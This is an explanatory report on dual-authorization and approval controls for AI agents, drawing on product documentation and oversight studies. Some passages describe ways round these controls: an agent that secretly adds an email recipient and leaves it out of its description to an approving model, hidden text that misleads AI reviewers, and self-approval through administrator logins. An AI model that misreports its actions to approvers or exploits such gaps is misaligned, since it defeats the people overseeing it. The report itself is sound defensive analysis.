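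An absence partway through the process is harder to handle. Suppose Omar and Li approve the payment, and then Tom falls ill. Li can't release the money because she has already approved the payment, and Sara has no authority to release it. The payment would have gone through if the system had asked Omar and Sara to approve it and kept Li available to release the money. A system can therefore improve resiliency just by choosing whom to ask first.

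With agents, the answer can change while the payment is pending. If Sara corrects the delivery address in the agent's draft, she joins C, and this may remove the last spare approver. The system should repeat the test whenever somebody joins C and could warn Sara before it saves her edit.

### Absences and emergencies

Companies usually allow some exception when the required people are unavailable. They need to check whether each exception would let one person both request and release a payment, or supply both approvals.

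A company can accept approvals from deputies only if it counts approvers by person rather than by role. Otherwise, if Omar goes on leave and names Li as his deputy, Li could approve once for herself and once for Omar. If he names Emma, she could approve her own request. Deputies should therefore sign in as themselves and pass the same eligibility and separation checks as any other substitute. Omar should never lend a colleague his key, because the colleague could then approve twice and the log would show one approval from each of them.

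Letting an unanswered request lapse is safe, but counting silence as agreement is dangerous. Emma could submit her payment on a Friday evening, when she knows Li is travelling, and wait for Li's approval to appear automatically. AWS suggests automatic approval after a timeout only for low-risk changes and sends riskier ones to a backup approver. Even for low-risk changes, the log should record that nobody answered. A short expiry can also waste an approval. Under Schrock's default, Omar's signature becomes useless if Li needs 20 minutes longer, so both should finish studying the payment before either signs.

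Escalation can fail the test because it usually sends the request to someone more senior. A finance director who receives an overdue request may feel entitled to approve it alone, which turns a two-person rule into a one-person rule whenever an approver is slow. The director's approval should replace only the missing one. The system also has to check the director against C, because Emma might escalate to the manager who told her over lunch to use this supplier, and he would then be approving his own idea.

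An emergency override openly allows one person to act alone. NIST describes this in AC-3(10), another entry in its catalogue, for situations such as a threat to human life or to the organisation's critical work. The organisation defines the conditions for using the override and the roles that may use it, and the system keeps an audit record. NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces an earlier wording that did not require dual authorization in such cases.

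Most real emergencies call for stopping something, such as an agent that is deleting records or paying a fraudster. The company can let any one approver pause the agent or freeze an account, and still require two to release money. Someone can correct a mistaken freeze within the hour, but a later review of a mistaken payment might only identify who misused the override and not recover the $400,000. Fraudsters also invent emergencies, for example by claiming that the factory will lose its equipment unless the money arrives tonight.

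Where one person must be able to act alone, as when an on-call engineer has to reverse a failed software change at 3 a.m., the override that allows this should cover only that kind of action and expire soon afterwards. It should alert other people immediately, and somebody who did not use it should review the action the next day. The company should also count how often people use the override, because one that someone uses every week has become the normal procedure.

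Small teams may never have enough people for a second approver. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, tells an agency where one individual performs every role to use compensating controls, such as stricter personnel security and more auditing. One person can still act alone under these controls, but somebody is more likely to notice. This works only if that person can't edit the audit records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces NIST's entry on separation of duties, says that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions.

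A better option for a two-person firm is to have an outside accountant give the second approval for its few largest payments, those above a set amount. If the accountant approves whatever the owner sends, however, the firm is paying for a second approval while still having only one person check its payments.

### Collusion and pressure

Dual authorization assumes that two people are less likely to do wrong together than one is alone. The Missouri Office of Administration states this as the principle behind the control, but gives no figures. The assumption is plausible because a dishonest employee who seeks a partner risks being reported. A second approver also makes it harder to trade approvals. For example, Omar and Li can't just take turns approving each other's payments if Sara must also approve each one.

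Two approvers can still defeat the rule by colluding. Schrock forbids anyone to claim that a quorum prevents collusion, and offers signatures that identify everyone who took part. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty. If the system picks two of three approvers at random, a particular payment goes to Omar and Li one time in three. With six approvers there are fifteen possible pairs, so the chance falls to one in fifteen. The system has to choose the pair and keep the same pair if the request is resubmitted, because Emma could otherwise withdraw and resubmit her request until it went to Omar and Li.

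Honest approvers can also act under threat. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice written at Sandia National Laboratories, begins with two robberies. In 1983, robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the two guards who held the keys and separate parts of the vault's combination, and left with gold worth about £26 million. An employee had told them which guards to look for. In 2004, robbers took hostages from the families of a Northern Bank official in Belfast and his supervisor, who both had keys to the vault. The two men let the robbers in after their colleagues had gone home, and the robbers took £26.5 million.

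In both cases, the criminals knew whom to threaten and could reach both people. A company can make this harder by keeping its list of approvers private and choosing approvers who work in different places. A delay before the largest payments would also give other people time to notice that something is wrong.

Pressure from a superior is much more common and needs no threat. If Li manages Omar and has already approved the payment, Omar may sign because disagreeing with her seems unwise. The record then shows valid signatures from two eligible people, even though only Li judged the payment. The company can require approvers from different reporting lines, or at least hide Li's decision until Omar has made his.

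Schrock's draft treats a refusal as a signed, named decision, so nobody can later pass it off as a missing answer. This keeps Omar's objection on record, but it also lets his manager see that he objected. A company could let auditors see who refused and show everyone else only that the payment did not get enough approvals. This hides very little when there are only two approvers, because if Li approved the payment, she knows Omar didn't.

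## What agent products and AI laboratories enforce

A company that buys an agent product gets some approval rules with it and has to build the rest. How much it must build depends on whether the product lets the company specify who may approve, bars the requester from approving, rechecks the approver's eligibility when the action runs, and keeps a record that an outsider can verify.

Most products pause for approval, but usually ask the person who gave the agent its task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial use, 59 papers and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent works, sixteen let users limit where the agent can act, and fourteen let them write rules for it. The survey defines runtime approval as users accepting or rejecting individual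 operations, so Emma confirming her own request would count the same as Omar approving it. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the fifteen systems can send a request to a second person.

Wang and colleagues argue that so many companies chose human approval because it works better than automated checks. The survey is weak evidence for this, since companies may also have chosen it because a confirmation prompt is easy to add and leaves the user responsible for what happens next.

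### GitHub's rules for its own coding agent

GitHub sells both a coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, and the system in which companies approve code. Suppose Nadia, the engineer who maintains the customer database, asks Copilot to change the billing software. Copilot writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

Administrators decide whose approval counts. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, required approvals must come from people with write access, meaning they can change the code. Administrators can also require approval from a code owner, someone listed as responsible for particular files, or from up to 15 named teams. The company could require a billing team member to approve every change to the billing software. These settings cover the approver's role and authority, so a company that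 also cares about training or conflicts of interest has to consider them when choosing team members.

According to the September 2026 version of GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, Nadia's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. She can still approve the pull request, according to the wording GitHub used in May. This rule matters only if the repository where the company keeps this code requires approvals. Otherwise, Nadia can merge the change without anyone else.

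GitHub can enforce this because it runs the agent and records who asked for the change. It lists Copilot as the code's author and the person who requested the code as co-author. GitHub similarly attributes a pull request from scheduled work to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it. The documentation describes these protections for Copilot's agent. If the company runs a different agent under its own bot account, GitHub may have no record that Nadia gave the instruction, and the company would have to supply one.

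People who edit the agent's work are harder to exclude from approving it. Administrators can choose to require approval from someone other than the last person to add code, but this setting, like ContextNest's author rule, can still let earlier contributors approve the work.

Nadia can, however, give a different approval for the same change. Automated workflows, such as tests, may have access to passwords and keys, so someone with write access must approve them before they run on Copilot's code. GitHub's instructions for this step are written for the person reviewing Copilot's work, who may well be the person who asked for it. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* that administrators can now remove the step to get test results faster.

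### What GitHub checks after an approval

If administrators turn on the relevant setting, GitHub records the proposed change as it stood when it was approved and dismisses the approval if the change is later altered, even by a merge elsewhere in the code. GitHub's rules describe no equivalent check on the approver. A company that needs one should test what happens when an approver loses write access after approving a change but before the merge.

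Merged code may need another approval before it goes live. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can name up to six people or teams as reviewers for a deployment. Only one of them has to approve, and reviewers need only read access, which is less than they need to approve code.

Until October 2023, a reviewer who started a deployment in GitHub Actions could also approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) introduced a setting to prevent this, which remains optional. The setting ensures that one person starts a deployment and another approves it. GitHub says this means more than one person always reviews a deployment, which is an overstatement because the person who starts it may not have reviewed anything. The setting also checks the approver only against whoever started the deployment, so if a colleague starts the deployment of a change Nadia wrote, Nadia can approve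 it as long as she is a listed reviewer.

GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a pull request that nobody has approved. By default, they can also force a deployment past its protection rules, although a company can switch this off. The rule that bars Nadia's approval therefore protects very little if she is an administrator. Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge pull requests, but another agent using an administrator's login could, as happened at Bashi AI.

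Copilot's agent has signed all of its code changes since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). An outsider can use the signature to confirm that the code came from the agent and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't prove who approved the change, so an auditor has to rely on GitHub's records for that.

### What agent frameworks leave to the developer

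Companies that build their own agents often start from a framework, a kit of ready-made code. Frameworks can pause an agent for approval, but developers have to decide who may give it.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, August 2026 documentation for its Agents framework, includes example code for approving expense requests. The function that records an approval accepts whatever approver name the calling program supplies, and the sample "approve" button sends the name "admin". Another example, for actions that need several approvers, rejects a second approval under the same user ID but doesn't check whether any approver is also the requester.

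These are teaching examples, and a careful developer would take the approver's identity from a verified login. A developer who copied them unchanged would get a log that lists "admin" as the approver when Emma approves her own expense. The developer also creates the example's audit table, and nothing in the sample code stops someone from changing an entry later, although Cloudflare describes the table as immutable.

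Cloudflare provides more protection for code that an agent writes itself. The framework stores the exact call and its arguments, waits for approval, and then runs that call. The sample approval function receives only the identifier of the paused run, so the developer must still add the approver's identity and any eligibility check.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten frameworks to test whether they keep an approval tied to the action. They ran nine with a stand-in for the AI model and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no approval feature. The researchers tested two separate approval mechanisms in each of two other frameworks, which gave them twelve sets of results.

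In eight cases, it was possible to measure whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. The OpenAI Agents SDK, version 0.23.1, passed because it rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones. LangGraph, version 1.2.15, failed because it runs whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, so anyone able to change that state can change the action after approval. In both frameworks, restoring an earlier state can let one approval take effect twice.

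Kodathala and colleagues concluded from the code interfaces that none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The frameworks store approvals as unsigned entries, which anyone with write access to the store could forge. The researchers were able to test seven mechanisms for a limit on how many requests an agent could send to an approver within one run, and none had one.

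The audit covers the frameworks' default behavior. A development team can close several of the gaps by making each approval valid only once and allowing only a trusted service to resume a run. The researchers also built a competing design that meets most of their own criteria, so their choice of criteria deserves some caution. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used coding agents. Their tests assume a single user who owns the agent, so they don't show whether any framework keeps the requester and the approver apart.

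### Sending the request to another device

An approval service outside the agent can at least send the request to a chosen person. In March 2026, IBM described a design it developed with Auth0, which sells login services, and Yubico, which makes security keys. The design uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that lets an application ask a login service to contact a person on a separate device.

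If Emma's company used this design, its purchasing agent would run on IBM's watsonx.ai and propose the $400,000 payment. A "consent engine" would compare the payment with the company's policy. Routine payments would go through without approval. For this one, Auth0 would ask Omar to approve or reject the payment and show him details such as the amount and the supplier. For the riskiest actions, he would also have to touch a Yubico security key.

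If the agent has no access to Omar's device, it cannot answer a request sent there. But CIBA does not establish that Omar is the right person to ask. The application names the user for the login service to contact, and the standard does not compare that user with the requester. If the policy named Emma, she would receive the request, touch her key and approve her own payment. The consent engine therefore has to apply the separation and eligibility rules before it sends the request, and the company has to recheck Omar's authority when the payment runs.

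IBM claims that the key provides non-repudiation, meaning that Omar could not later deny authorizing the action. That is true only if the signed data include a fingerprint of the payment, as in Schrock's receipts. Even then, Kodathala and colleagues note that this kind of key signs data without displaying them. Omar sees only what the approval page shows him, so the page has to show the payment accurately. IBM is one of the three sellers, and its account includes no test results.

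The table compares these products on all four points. "Developer" means that the company's own programmers have to build the check.

| Product | Names who may approve | Bars the requester | Rechecks when the action runs | Record an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub pull requests, September 2026 | Yes, by access, file owner or team | Yes, for Copilot's agent, where approvals are required | The code, if the setting is on; no check of the approver described | Signed code, but no signed approval |
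| GitHub deployments | Yes, up to six people or teams | Optional | No check of the approver described | None described |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Developer | Developer | The action's arguments; developer for the approver | No |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |
| Cloudflare Agents, August 2026 | Developer | Developer | Runs the stored call in generated code; developer for the approver | Developer |
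| IBM, Auth0 and Yubico, March 2026 | Yes, through the company's policy | Depends on that policy | Depends on the application | Possible, if the key signs the action's details |

### The laboratories' own rules

AI laboratories also need approval rules for their own staff, especially for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards. In a June 2024 post about securing its research infrastructure, OpenAI described requiring several parties to approve an employee's access to storage holding sensitive weights, with that access expiring after a set time. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the stricter security measures it was introducing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets target security levels, which draw on a RAND study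 and describe how capable an attacker the defences should withstand.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and they concern people who want access to weights. They don't cover who may approve an action that a laboratory's own agent proposes. Once employees file access requests through agents, a two-party rule needs the same safeguards against self-approval as Emma's payment.

### When the second reviewer is software

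In September 2026, GitHub introduced a setting that lets its AI reviewer, Copilot, submit an approval that counts toward the required number, so a required approval no longer has to come from a person (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. The attraction is speed, since a review usually takes less than 30 seconds.

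Many companies set their approval rules when only a person could approve. In a repository that requires one approval, the rule used to guarantee that a colleague had agreed to any change Nadia wrote herself. Once an administrator turns on Copilot's approvals, Copilot can give that approval instead. If it does, A, the set of people who approved, is empty.

It is less clear what happens when Copilot's agent wrote the change. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer could give the agent's pull requests a full review. The documentation on approvals does not specify whether the reviewer can supply the required approval for them. If it can, Nadia could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it and merge it herself. GitHub stated in June that a person must review and merge the agent's work, but that was before Copilot could approve anything. Until GitHub clarifies this,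 a company should test this case before turning on Copilot approvals.

The requester can also influence the AI reviewer. GitHub explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Whoever writes the change can therefore alter how Copilot reviews it. The requester can also choose between a "lite" review, which looks for obvious problems, and a more thorough one. A company would not let Emma write Omar's instructions or decide how carefully he checks her payment. Administrators can reduce the problem by not allowing Copilot to approve changes to the instruction files.

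How well a model judges a request depends on how the request is described to it. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. In one example, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent had secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but all 15 refused when they saw a summary that separate software had produced from the actual email. Across the attacks tested, the models caught 30 percent with the agent's description and 98 percent with the independent summary.

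With the independent summary, the models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The tests used prepared attacks on tool calls such as emails and payments, so they don't show how often an AI reviewer would miss a fault in a long code change. Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that hidden text in a document that misleads the agent may mislead a reviewing model in the same way. Shared errors of this kind also make a second human approver less useful.

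A company can use an AI reviewer and still require a person's approval. If it requires two approvals instead of one and Copilot can supply only one of them, someone else has to give the other. Nadia's approval doesn't count if she asked Copilot's agent for the change. The company can also require a named team made up only of people to approve changes to important files. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues also tested, advice from a language model cannot satisfy a policy that requires a human decision.

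Letting the AI reviewer block changes but not approve them is even safer. The reviewer can then catch mistakes without replacing the human approver, though it will also raise some false alarms that someone has to resolve.

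## Whether a separate approver catches errors

Suppose Omar is eligible, had no part in Emma's request and still holds his role when the payment runs. His approval can help the company in three ways. It may deter Emma from paying a false supplier, because she knows a colleague will see the payment. Omar may catch a mistake that she or the agent made. And if the payment goes wrong, the company knows who was responsible for approving it. The company can get one of these benefits without the others. For example, if Omar approved every payment without reading it, he would catch no mistakes, but he would still deter Emma until she found out.

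Most of the evidence is about whether reviewers catch errors, and it comes from recent studies of people reviewing AI agents and older studies of hospitals. In most of the agent studies, the reviewer was the person running the agent, which is Emma's role, not Omar's.

### How often people approve agents' actions

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent. The two figures may describe different groups of users, so they don't show that the rate has risen.

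A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 5 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent, more than these users do. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, but people often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 agent users and found that only 3 read the prompts carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that an action no longer needs approval.

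Reviewers also seem to approve more readily as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The rise was tied to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, so improvements in the agents probably don't explain it. Reviewers may still have learned which changes needed less attention, and their approvals and comments don't show how many faults they missed.

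### Experiments with planted errors

The easiest way to measure detection is to plant errors, so that researchers know which actions were wrong. A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

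These testers had less reason to be careful than Omar would, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't explain the fall during a session, because they were just as low at the start.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, used subtler errors. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

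In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. The table shows how far participants got with all the defects.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
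| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost everyone checked something, so an activity log would make participants look diligent even in most of the failures. Omar could similarly open the invoice, confirm the $400,000 total, and never ask whether the bank account belongs to the supplier.

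### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Studies of this practice can therefore examine what a second person contributes, which most of the agent experiments leave out.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The observers recorded whether each double-check was independent or "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out a calculated dose and asking a colleague to confirm it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

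Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 92.5 percent of these and an independent check for 36, or 1 percent. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher.

This result shows that a rule requiring two people can reliably get two people to take part but almost never get them to judge separately. If Li tells Omar that the bank details are correct and Omar agrees without checking them, their company has the same problem, even though its log shows two approvals. The result doesn't show that independent checks fail, because 36 such checks are too few to judge.

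The check was optional for the other 1,577 doses. Nurses chose to have 416 of them checked, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. They may have checked more attentively when the decision was theirs. Careful nurses may also have both asked for more checks and made fewer errors. An observational study cannot fully separate these explanations.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates or harm. Only three studies were of good quality, and only one of those found a significant association with fewer errors. None measured harm to patients. The largest randomised trial, with 129,234 doses, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards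 the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the trial's researchers questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. The trial also relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, so it probably missed many.

In another randomised trial, researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses treating a simulated patient. In the single-check group, 9 percent caught a wrong dose and 54 percent caught a wrong drug, compared with 33 and 100 percent in the double-check group. The difference may not all be due to the second person, because the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin, which the double-check group gave. The sample was also so small that the dose result could be due to chance. If one nurse catches 9 percent of wrong doses, two working independently should catch about 17 percent. The rest of the increase to 33 percent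 probably came from chance, the choice of drug or greater care by the first nurse.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, replied to the review with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued that hospitals should still use independent double-checks judiciously. Both positions fit the evidence, because the studies give little support to double-checking as hospitals usually practise it and have hardly tested independent checks.

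### Why a second person misses the error

The most common failure in the children's hospital was that the second person relied on the first. Schrock's concern that nobody may feel responsible when several people check also appears in research on nurses. Even reviewers who don't influence each other can overlook the same things, as in the earlier calculation of shared misses. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same planted commands that it showed the testers. The reviewer missed 116 of them, and the testers caught 6 of those 116, or 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of all the planted commands.

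Checkers may also look at the wrong details, or miss the fault in the right ones. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could have intercepted, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted drug hazards, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates, while doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy. That supports the earlier advice to choose approvers who know different things.

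An approver who sees only the agent's summary may be unable to find an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used a web agent to order food. The person believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed two. In a later study, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

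A prompt that shows the exact command can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run an installation script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Omar would face the same problem if a request to "run payment batch 17" didn't list the payments.

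Time and knowledge also affect whether an approver catches errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to a proper check. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time went to fixing the defect. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests an approver's knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with agents.

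### Tests of repairs

All of these may be problems with the design of the approval process rather than with separate approval itself. The company could show Omar the real payment, hide Li's decision from him and send him fewer requests. The fixes that researchers have tested have had mixed results.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the screen to list the requirements of each task, mark whether the agent had met them, and link each mark to the evidence. Twelve people judged finished work with both screens, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. They judged 73 percent of the answers correctly with the old screen and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old screen and 4.8 with the new one.

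The marks on the new screen came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed that requirement as met. A screen built from independent evidence might do much better. Kodathala and colleagues found that AI models acting as approvers did much better when separate software wrote the summary. Whether people would improve as much has not been tested.

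Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through. Participants resolved 28 percent of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51 percent after it. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

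A company could give similar feedback by planting false payments among the real ones and telling approvers which ones they missed. This can be done safely, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the vendor changed only the text on the screen so that no dangerous command could run even if a tester approved it.

Occasional tests may not keep people alert for long. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a planted payment once a month would measure Omar's attention but do little to maintain it.

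*Options, Not Clicks* limits the damage from an inattentive click by making "Always Allow" cover only actions within a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool. This reduces the number of later prompts but doesn't help anyone recognise a bad request.

The hospital evidence is too limited to show whether blind second review, in which the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided, helps catch errors. A company could test this by planting errors in payments and randomly assigning each payment to either a blind second review or one in which the second reviewer sees the first decision.

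### Deterrence and responsibility

Deterrence is harder to measure than detection because nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to attempt. Researchers can compare fraud losses at organisations with and without separation of duties, but these organisations usually differ in other ways. Large companies tend to have more controls and more money to steal. A company may introduce a second approver because it has just suffered a fraud. Good controls can also reveal thefts that would otherwise stay hidden.

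*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Units with no double-check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so there may be another explanation. Units with many errors may have introduced the partial check in response, or units with the check may have recorded errors more carefully. To avoid this problem when studying fraud, a company could introduce separate approval at randomly chosen branches first and compare their losses with losses at the other branches.

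An approver who misses most false payments can still deter someone who would have to cheat repeatedly. Suppose Emma submits one false payment a month and Omar catches each with probability 0.136, the rate among Anthropic's testers. If his chances are independent from month to month, he has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.864¹²) of catching at least one within a year. A single theft of $400,000 would still get through 86 percent of the time. Deterrence therefore protects least against a single payment large enough to be worth the risk.

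A company can use an approval record to assign responsibility whether or not the approver noticed anything. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that people can remain formally responsible for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to judge it. If Omar had two minutes and a misleading summary, the company could see from the record whom to ask, but blaming him would not prevent the next error. An investigator would also need to know what he saw and how long he had.

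### Whether barring the requester helps

None of these agent studies compares a requester with a separate approver on the same proposed actions, so they cannot show whether Omar would catch more of the agent's mistakes than Emma would.

The argument doesn't depend on such a comparison for fraud, because a dishonest Emma will never refuse her own false payments, and Omar is an improvement if he catches even some of them. Either person could be better at catching honest mistakes. Emma knows which equipment she wanted and might see at once that the agent had ordered the wrong model. But if a forged invoice has already deceived her, Omar is more likely to question it. A company can benefit from both people's checks by asking Emma to confirm that the proposal matches her request before it goes to Omar, as long as her confirmation doesn't count as an approval.

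*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt to measure the difference. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, using one of four screens. Some requests were unsafe and others legitimate, so a participant could not succeed by refusing everything. Two of the screens showed the same facts in different layouts, which separates the effect of layout from that of extra information.

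Researchers could test separation of duties by having half the participants instruct the agent themselves and the other half review those same requests. Both groups would need the same screen and the same amount of time. The planted errors should include both departures from what the requester asked for and false information that the requester had already accepted, because a test with only one kind would favour one group. Laboratory results would also need to be confirmed in real companies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. An approver who handles payments every day may behave quite differently from a volunteer who reviews twelve of them.

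## Setting the rules according to risk

Omar's queue may hold a $200 order for printer paper as well as Emma's $400,000 payment. If the company has one rule for both, a rule strict enough for the equipment makes the paper wait for two approvers, and a rule light enough for the paper lets a single careless click release $400,000. Many companies and regulators therefore favour rules that vary with risk. The argument has four steps:

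1. Systems and actions differ in how much harm they can do.
2. Every approval costs time and attention.
3. Attention that approvers spend on harmless actions is lost to dangerous ones.
4. The conditions for approval should therefore be stricter where the risk is higher.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is plainly true of an agent that drafts emails and one that pays suppliers. But the argument holds only if the company can also tell which actions are dangerous before they run. The amount of a payment is a fair guide to its risk. An email is harder to rate, because it might contain a lunch invitation or a promise that binds the company to a contract.

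There is some evidence for the second premise. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking, while use of the AI model makes up 20 to 25 percent. When banks use agents to take on new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of the runs. These figures come from its own analysis, and oversight may still cost little if the total running costs are small. In its illustration of a customer opening an account, two to four teams oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

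Whether the third premise holds depends on how the company organises the work. Anthropic's testers refused less often as they saw more prompts, which fits the premise, but the experiment didn't test whether fewer prompts would have kept them alert. Suppose Omar has two hours a day to review 60 payments, or two minutes each. If 54 of them no longer need his review, he can spend 20 minutes on each of the other six. This doesn't help if the company fills the time he saves with other work. Seeing fewer routine payments may also leave him less sure what a normal one looks like.

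The conclusion goes further than the premises, which concern only conditions that take up people's time, such as a second approver or a phone call to the supplier. Software can compare the approver with the requester and reread the directory in a fraction of a second, so low risk is a poor reason to skip those checks. The argument supports varying whether the company asks for an independent approval, and from how many people, but not accepting an approval from someone who is ineligible or who made the request.

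### The risk of a system and the risk of an action

A system's risk depends on its access (what it can change), its autonomy (how much it does before a person reviews it) and its scale (how many actions it takes in an hour). The risk of a single action depends on how much money it involves, whether the company can reverse it, and how many people it affects. Emma's purchasing agent is a high-risk system because it can move money, but most of its actions are small payments to familiar suppliers. If the company rated only the system, even an order for printer paper would need two approvers.

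Rating the risk of each action separately would miss the effect of scale. Suppose a customer-service agent grants 5,000 refunds an hour, each for $20. No single refund justifies an approval, but if the agent misreads the refund policy, it could pay out $100,000 within an hour. The company needs a control on the whole system, such as an hourly cap on refunds above which the agent stops until someone has reviewed them.

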